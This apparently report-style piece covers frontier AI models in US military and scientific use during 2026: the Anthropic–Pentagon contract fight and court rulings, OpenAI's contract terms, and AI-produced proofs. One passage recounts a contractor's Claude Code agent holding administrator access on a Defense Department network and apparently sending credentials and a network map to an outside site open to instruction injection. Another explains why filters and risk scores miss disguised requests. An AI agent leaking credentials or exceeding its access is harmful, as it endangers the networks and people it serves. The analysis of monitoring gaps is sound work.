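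MeriTalk reported both results from a conference talk by Hetrick, who heads the team that built the tools and gave no error rates. The results are good evidence that military staff can save time with tools built around their jobs. But both compare work with AI to work without it, so they don't show whether civilian tools would have saved more.

Sankar made a much larger claim about Maven, that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that would cut the work from 4,000 hours to 4. Sankar was speaking as a supplier, and his figures measure only speed.

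A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Clubic. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputed this and thought human error was more likely, but said he was waiting for the final investigation. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part.

### An unapproved agent on a Pentagon network

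Models can also reach a military network without approval. On 29 October WIRED reported that a contractor from the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal account for the programming agent Claude Code to a Defense Department system earlier in the year. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* summarises the account from WIRED's unnamed sources. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which held controlled unclassified information on NIPRNet.

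The contractor reportedly gave the agent login details so that it could write code and start cloud servers. Those details gave it administrator access and let it bypass normal login checks. The agent ran for about two months and appears to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The US standards agency NIST had already flagged that site for a weakness that could let attackers slip instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials.

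Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations "to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not tell WIRED who had conducted the investigation or whether it was denying the connection itself. The department declined to comment on its systems.

Even WIRED's account includes no sign that anyone exploited the website's weakness or entered a classified network. The former NSA hacker Jake Williams raised a less direct danger. Developers often test software on NIPRNet before moving it to SIPRNet or JWICS, so harmful code could behave normally in the test and cause damage after staff carry it across the air gap.

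The alleged route skipped nearly every step that ChatGPT Mil went through. Nobody had built a closed environment for the agent or checked what it could reach, and Claude Code normally sends its work to a model on outside servers. If the story is true, the contractor took this risk to automate programming, the kind of work for which frontier models are most useful. Delays in providing official tools make such shortcuts more tempting, though they don't excuse them.

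### Allied and Chinese forces

Much less is public about other armed forces' use of frontier models. NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, and some US allies use it to share intelligence with Washington. But Palantir can connect Maven to models from several companies, so a country's use of Maven doesn't show which model its officers have.

The same uncertainty applies to Britain. Its Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for military planning and targeting. The partnership is good evidence that the ministry is interested in systems like Maven, but weak evidence that British forces use any particular frontier model.

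Poulson reports in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* that Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, has disclosed two small contracts with Anthropic since May, for training and software licences. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Germany. These arrangements concern intelligence or computer security and don't show that the countries' soldiers use the models in operations.

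Chinese military researchers have worked with open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. In October 2025 it reported on military procurement notices for systems using DeepSeek's models. Research papers and procurement notices show what an army wants to try, but the systems may never reach its units. Open weights would make deployment easier, because the army could copy a model onto an isolated network without asking its developer.

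## Who limits military use

A frontier model on a US military network is subject to limits from its supplier, the Defense Department and the rest of the government. Most of the people who could enforce these limits cannot see how the military uses the model. The table shows who can detect a breach of each kind of limit and who can respond.

| Source of the limit | Who can see a breach | Who can act on it |
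|---|---|---|
| Supplier's contract | Users and their commanders; the supplier only if it has monitoring or staff on the network | The supplier, by objecting or ending the contract |
| Safeguards in or around the model | Users, when the model refuses; the department's testers | The supplier, by changing the safeguards; the department, by replacing the model |
| Military policy | Commanders, department lawyers and weapons reviewers | The defence secretary, who can also change the policy |
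| Statute | Department lawyers, inspectors general and cleared congressional staff | Prosecutors and courts; Congress, by amending the law |
| Courts | Judges, but only what the parties put before them | Judges, once someone entitled to sue brings a case |
| Congress | Committee members and cleared staff, if the department informs them | Congress, through subpoenas, budgets and new laws |
| Inspectors general | Cleared auditors and investigators | The department, if it accepts their recommendations |

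In 2026 the contract mattered most, because Anthropic and the department could not agree on one.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department had a version for national security work called Claude Gov. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The department worked under these limits for about two years and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

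In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The department now wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Amodei told Michael, who negotiated for the department, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He objected to its use for surveillance because legislators had not written existing law with AI's abilities in mind.

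Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, it might treat the company as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The formal designations were dated 3 March, but Michael was still negotiating the next morning, when he emailed Amodei that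 "we are very close here".

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. The first, Section 3252 of the US military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it.

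Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on the first statute on 27 August. She held that the company did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, that the department had skipped required steps, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In his original justification, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation or alter its behaviour. By August the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

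In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's motives did not matter under the second statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the first statute.

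The majority's reasoning does not fit the dispute well. The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms, and according to Lin's order, the company had no technical means of enforcing them on military networks. The majority relied instead on refusals built into the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority cited past cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The government's main example in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

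The two courts also disagreed about why the department had acted. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a contract dispute and pointed out that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Michael's memo of 2 March partly supports both views. It says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The second passage is hard to explain if only the contract mattered, since press criticism doesn't make software less reliable.

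Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the statute do. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

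On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

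Going into December, Anthropic has won against one designation and lost against the other. Unless the full court takes the case and reverses the panel, the department may keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling also removed Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, though the government was expected to appeal.

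The surviving designation may still have wide effects. If a contractor's human resources software runs on Claude, for example, it is unclear whether the contractor is using Claude to perform its government contract. National Law Review expects some companies to avoid the question by dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic could then lose some of the civilian business that Lin's ruling was meant to protect.

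### Who should decide

The core of the department's case is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has that kind of power over Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier of critical military AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. For example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer a call. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

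Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, but argues that a developer knows where its own model fails and shouldn't have to supply the model for tasks it can't do safely. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also offered repeatedly to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal did not have to leave the military without AI.

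The company's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because it has some of the best evidence on whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. How much the state should know about its citizens is a political question that elected legislators have a better claim to settle. Until they do, a company is entitled to decline the work. The department's argument justifies finding a supplier with fewer restrictions, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a much weaker reason for stopping military contractors from buying Claude for their civilian offices.

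### OpenAI's contract and its July principles

OpenAI agreed terms for classified networks on the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, including surveillance language added on 2 March. The company claims to uphold the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. It restated all three in its national security principles of 8 July, which Broadband Breakfast quotes. The table compares the two versions.

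| Subject | Published contract terms | July principles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The department may use the model for "all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols | Companies help to inform decisions but do not make them alone | The contract leaves lawful uses to the department, apart from the limits below |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No use to direct autonomous weapons | The contract term depends on another rule requiring human control |
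| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data | No mass domestic surveillance | The contract term also covers small-scale surveillance, but only if it is deliberate |
| High-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No high-stakes automated decisions | The contract term again depends on other rules |
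| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws permit | Not one of the three stated limits | Only the contract deals with it separately |

The July principles are stricter on weapons and automated decisions than the published clauses they are supposed to describe. OpenAI may have agreed further terms that it hasn't published. But if the department weakened its policy on human control, the published clauses could allow the model to do more.

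OpenAI denies this. It says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The clause on testing does cite a dated version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons. But the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date, so it supports OpenAI's claim much less.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports a similar gap in Altman's announcement of the deal. He promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to existing Pentagon policy and stops short of Anthropic's ban. The article also reports that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic terms containing some of the company's own language. According to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic feared the department could still set the restrictions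 aside when it thought it necessary.

The department also assured OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which specialises in intercepting communications, would not use the service without a new agreement. The assurance covers only OpenAI's models, and the NSA has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos.

### What "lawful" leaves out

A clause that allows every lawful use places no limits on the department beyond those already in law, though it may give a supplier grounds to end the contract if the department breaks the law. The government's own lawyers make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret, so a company that would disagree with their opinion may never hear of it.

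Surveillance law has gaps that AI could make much more important. Suppose an agency wants to know who attended a protest. Data brokers sell location records from phone apps, and US agencies have bought them without a warrant. An analyst might need weeks to match the records to names, home addresses and social media posts for a few dozen people, while a model could do it for thousands in an afternoon. Each purchase might be lawful even if the combined result is the kind of mass surveillance that Anthropic wanted to rule out. OpenAI's March clause goes further than requiring lawful use, because it expressly covers tracking Americans with purchased data.

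The main gap in the law on weapons is reliability. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they don't set a maximum error rate for software. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* asked whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour might be too catastrophic to accept. A lawyer can approve a use in principle without knowing the answer, and the developer may not know it either.

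### Checking compliance on a classified network

Anthropic cannot check directly how the military uses Claude Gov. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but according to Lin's order, the company can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. The company can't read the prompts either. This largely settles a February disagreement between two of Axios' sources, one of whom doubted that Anthropic could see enough to be comfortable with every use, while the other insisted that it could. Anthropic may still hear about a use from a contractor or a journalist.

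An unmonitored limit still has some value. Officers who know about it may obey it, department lawyers can cite it, and a whistleblower can point to a definite rule. But a commander who decides to ignore it has little reason to fear that the supplier will find out.

OpenAI structured its deal so that it could better monitor how its model is used. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own filters, which it can update, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working on the project. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.

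Such monitoring can work on a classified network if the department gives the staff enough access. Filters would probably catch an explicit request to track an American citizen, but would have more trouble with a request that leaves out the important facts. If an analyst uploads 500 messages and asks who knows whom, the task looks much the same whether the writers are foreign soldiers or students in Ohio. An OpenAI engineer who recognised a breach could not tell the public, and might not be allowed to tell colleagues without clearance. The company could terminate the contract, but it couldn't undo what the department had already done.

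OpenAI is also too confident that cloud-only access protects against autonomous weapons, which it argues need a model running on the device. A model in the cloud could choose targets and send them to weapons over a network, although a drone that has to keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio would need a model on board. Bloomberg Government notes that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems, although they are easier to control or cut off.

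The September ruling gives suppliers a reason not to keep as much control as OpenAI does. OpenAI can change its filters while the department is using the model, whereas Anthropic can't alter a deployed copy of Claude Gov. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as "manipulating" it, live filters probably do too. The department accepted OpenAI's filters and has no reason to object now, but it could try to use the same statute against the company in a later dispute.

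### What the department and Congress can do

Directive 3000.09 is the department's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The version that OpenAI's contract cites, dated 25 January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. The directive exempts some operator-supervised defensive systems from these reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

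The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. Because it regulates weapons, it also has little bearing on software that helps a person choose targets. An analyst could use Claude to compile a target list in Maven without triggering a weapons review, even if the officer who approves the list barely checks it.

The department can rewrite its own directive, and Congress has mostly just required it to report changes. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires notice of any change within 30 days. The 2025 act adds periodic reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. These provisions help the armed services committees ask informed questions, but none gives them a veto. To stop a use, Congress would have to withhold money or pass a specific ban. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

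The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Such reports could give officials a source of information besides military users. They would be of limited use for Claude Gov, because Anthropic can't report incidents it can't see.

The department's inspector general can more easily find out what a model did, because the office has investigators with security clearances and can demand documents. But it can only recommend changes. The defence secretary can also block an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence if he considers blocking it necessary for national security, though he must give Congress his reasons.

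Courts can act only after someone sues. Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it. People whom an agency monitors with a model's help usually wouldn't know they were being monitored. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the surveillance affected them.

Secrecy rules keep most of the remaining evidence from the public. Civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt. The Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold classified records and suppliers' confidential business information, so a journalist who requests a military AI contract may receive a heavily redacted copy. OpenAI's clauses are public because the company chose to publish them, and it chose which ones to quote. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses,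 so it would not reveal more about allied forces.

### Venezuela and Iran

The public learned about Claude's wartime uses mainly from journalists and then from the litigation. An April order from the D.C. Circuit, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), states that the Department of War began using Claude in connection with "various military operations" in 2024, but doesn't name the operations.

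The first operation publicly linked to Claude was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to Axios, the Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about Claude's use in the raid, which Anthropic denied. In court, Michael described a comment that an unnamed executive had made to a military software supplier. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic submitted news reports to the court that identified the operation at issue as the Maduro raid.

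Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities, questioned the operation's legality or meant something else. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before it acted that the company had no objection. There is good evidence that Claude had some part in the raid, since both sides argued about its use there, but the evidence does not establish what the model did.

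The United States began its strikes on Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. A phase-out period let the military keep using the model, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command did so. The military was less specific. It acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The detailed account of Claude's role therefore depends on anonymous sources, though it fits Michael's description of Anthropic's technology as part of the department's "warfighting systems". Anthropic could not supply the missing details either. Amodei was uncertain about Claude's part in the Minab school strike, which is normal for a supplier that can't see its customer's prompts.

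## Frontier models in scientific research

Scientists use frontier models under three arrangements. Developers run their own unreleased models on scientific problems, public laboratories use commercial models under agreements with the suppliers, and most university researchers buy the same products sold to the public. Several of the best-known results of 2026 came from models that only their developers could use, so other scientists could check the proofs but couldn't repeat the work that led to them.

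### Results from unreleased models

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found a better arrangement in 1946, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that the same was true of every arrangement.

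The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Erdős had used the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more unit distances.

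OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. Its staff tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The company published the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

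On 26 October, OpenAI and then Anthropic published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each with at most three variables. Trying every combination can take 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could solve every case in 2^(εn) steps if the constant ε was small enough.

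*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows with n but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of n, so it eventually falls below εn for any ε > 0.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's internal model found its proof on 16 October, and that the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language for computer-verifiable proofs. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that an internal Claude model reached a nearly identical proof on the same day. Three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's version easier to read before its release.

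An internal research version of Claude also proved Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about how hard it is to calculate the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Mathematicians can quickly calculate determinants of any size, but Claude's 70-page paper proves that no comparably fast method exists for permanents, at least for circuits that only add and multiply. Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

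| Result | Model and who ran it | What the developer published | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | Unnamed internal reasoning model, OpenAI | Proof and abridged reasoning | Outside mathematicians |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | Unnamed internal model, OpenAI | Paper and Lean proof | Lean, followed by an outside review |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | Internal Claude model, Anthropic | Paper and Lean proof | Lean |
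| Valiant's conjecture proved | Internal research version of Claude, Anthropic | Paper, Lean files and instructions for checking them | Lean and a second, independently written checker |

### Checking a proof without the model

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check 89 and 97 by multiplying them, whoever or whatever found them.

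The proof-checking program Lean makes long proofs easier to check. The author has to write out every step, however trivial. A small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from basic axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The kernel is conventional software that applies fixed rules, so people can rely on its results without trusting the AI model that wrote the proof.

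An outsider therefore needs only the Lean files and a computer to check a proof. They run the kernel and confirm that the proof contains no unproved placeholders and adds no axioms of its own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, for example, reports that Claude's proof of that theorem has no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose the Lean file for the Exponential Time Hypothesis allowed each variable to appear in only one condition. Such problems always have a solution, so Lean would correctly accept a proof that a fast algorithm solves them, but the result would have no bearing on the hypothesis. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes the same general point, that formal proofs are very sensitive to how the author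 states the theorem and that experts often have to check this.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a somewhat slower running time than its paper does, but still one fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

A machine check is the only practical way to verify some proofs. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than anyone could read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

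Outsiders began to build on the refutations within days, using published proofs and commercial models. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) worked with Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to calculate how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. For problems with as many conditions as variables, he lowered the threshold from about 2^33858 to about 2^420 conditions. This is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the algorithm has no practical use in its present form.

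Brunner and colleagues showed that many results based on the hypothesis still hold in slightly weaker form if they rest instead on an older conjecture from 1990. They used GPT-6.1 Sol to help with drafting and proof details. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends the speed-up from 3-SAT to every problem that a theoretical computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it.

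### Why experiments are harder to check

An experimental finding depends on the physical world, so no program can derive it from axioms. Suppose a developer reports that an unreleased model has designed a protein that blocks a virus. Another laboratory can make the protein and test it without the model, but only if the developer publishes its sequence. The laboratory also needs equipment, materials and probably weeks of work, and a failed test may only mean that the sample was impure.

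Claims about how much a model helped are even harder to check. To test Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, outsiders would have to do the same work with and without the model. Most biologists can't do this because they have only the public version, which has biology filters.

Similarly, a mathematical proof establishes a theorem but shows very little about the model that found it. OpenAI wrote that its model had solved the unit distance problem autonomously, but outsiders have only an abridged record of how it did so. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of Erdős problems in the collection or the number the model failed to solve, so the success could be typical or very rare.

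Anthropic gave more detail about a result from August, a new lower bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to resolve the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Outsiders can learn from this account that persistence mattered, but not how often the same instructions would succeed.

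Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who are organising the review of OpenAI's refutation, asked the company for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. In an AFP interview carried by The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that the thinking behind a human's solution is often more valuable than the solution. He thought access to the model was the closest substitute for that thinking when an AI produces the proof.

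Mathematicians have also criticised how OpenAI releases its results. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covered complaints about ten results that OpenAI obtained from Astra while developing the model internally. On 6 October, the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, which GeekWeek described as hard to read. Later that month, OpenAI chose outside reviewers in advance for its computer science and physics results.

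AGMAI, a mathematics panel that OpenAI created, advised companies against giving selected people priority access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the panel worried about unequal access, biased selection and companies using the reviewers' reputations to gain credibility. It wanted companies to publish results in scientific repositories, with Lean proofs and information about how they chose the problems, and to fund experts to analyse them.

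The panel's advice is sound for results with a Lean proof, because the company no longer needs famous scientists to vouch for them. Someone still has to explain the proof, but a company can pay for that after publication. Under OpenAI's approach, people who see a result early can also start follow-up work before anyone else.

### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

Publishing a proof is a poor option when others could use it to cause harm. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes them as saying they "are not publishing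 our methods or exact discovery timelines".

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and increased security around their most capable models. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public therefore has some independent confirmation, but has to trust officials because it cannot check the mathematics itself.

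Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering points out that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify, because anyone with the code could run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys. The AES result, a more subtle gain in speed, was harder to check.

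A company could demonstrate a practical attack without revealing how it works, for example by reading a secret message that an outsider has encrypted. This would not work for an attack that is still too slow to carry out. The December findings may be of this kind, since the companies ruled out an immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency nevertheless called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both descriptions can be true if attackers cannot use the weaknesses now but could learn to before everyone has replaced the old cryptography.

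Secrecy gives defenders time to switch to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. But the two companies found such weaknesses independently within a few months, so another developer may well find them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

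Frontier AI developers are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent people from using them to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Academic cryptographers test encryption by trying to break it, so these safeguards could block their work too.

### The Genesis Mission

The main American programme for using frontier models in public laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads with its 17 national laboratories. President Trump launched it with an executive order in November 2025. According to the department's *Genesis Mission* website, the programme will connect AI systems with supercomputers, experimental facilities and scientific data, and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

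On 18 December 2025 the US Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Such memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) states that some signatories had active projects and others had only expressed interest. The list also includes chipmakers, cloud companies, a consulting firm and XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions, so many signatories would not be supplying a frontier model.

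FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* describes partners with and without active projects with the department. Amazon Web Services was developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, and OpenAI was working across the national laboratories to bring its models into research. The start-up Radical AI had signed an agreement but had no active project.

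Anthropic's signature is particularly weak evidence of current use, because the company signed ten weeks before Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

The US Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, lists frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and for its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. It also describes agents, built on the best US commercial reasoning models, that can develop hypotheses, run simulations and carry out experiments. The department is training separate models on scientific data for fields such as chemistry and materials. A secure catalogue holds the models and agents so that laboratories can reuse them.

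| Part of the mission | Public evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 memorandums | Names of the signatories | Intentions; some signatories already had projects |
| OpenAI's models in the laboratories | FedScoop's report of work across the laboratories | In use by December 2025, on an unknown scale |
| Amazon's tools at Idaho | FedScoop's report of a joint project | In development in December 2025 |
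| Tuned models and agents | Fact sheet of April 2026 | Presented as part of what the team delivers, without launch dates |
| Models trained on scientific data | The same fact sheet | Still in training in April 2026 |

Neither the fact sheet nor the announcements give the number of scientists using these models, so they do not show whether the tuned models are everyday tools or small trials. The Defense Department, by contrast, has reported 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil.

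Less is public about the classified part. The fact sheet mentions the NNSA's tuned models but doesn't identify the commercial models behind them, the networks they run on or the tasks they perform. The December announcement mentions a request for companies' ideas on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security", with a January 2026 deadline. The mission's website lists its security aims as substitutes for scarce materials, faster manufacturing and new alloys for defence. Neither the fact sheet nor the website describes any nuclear weapons research, though it would be an obvious use for the NNSA's models.

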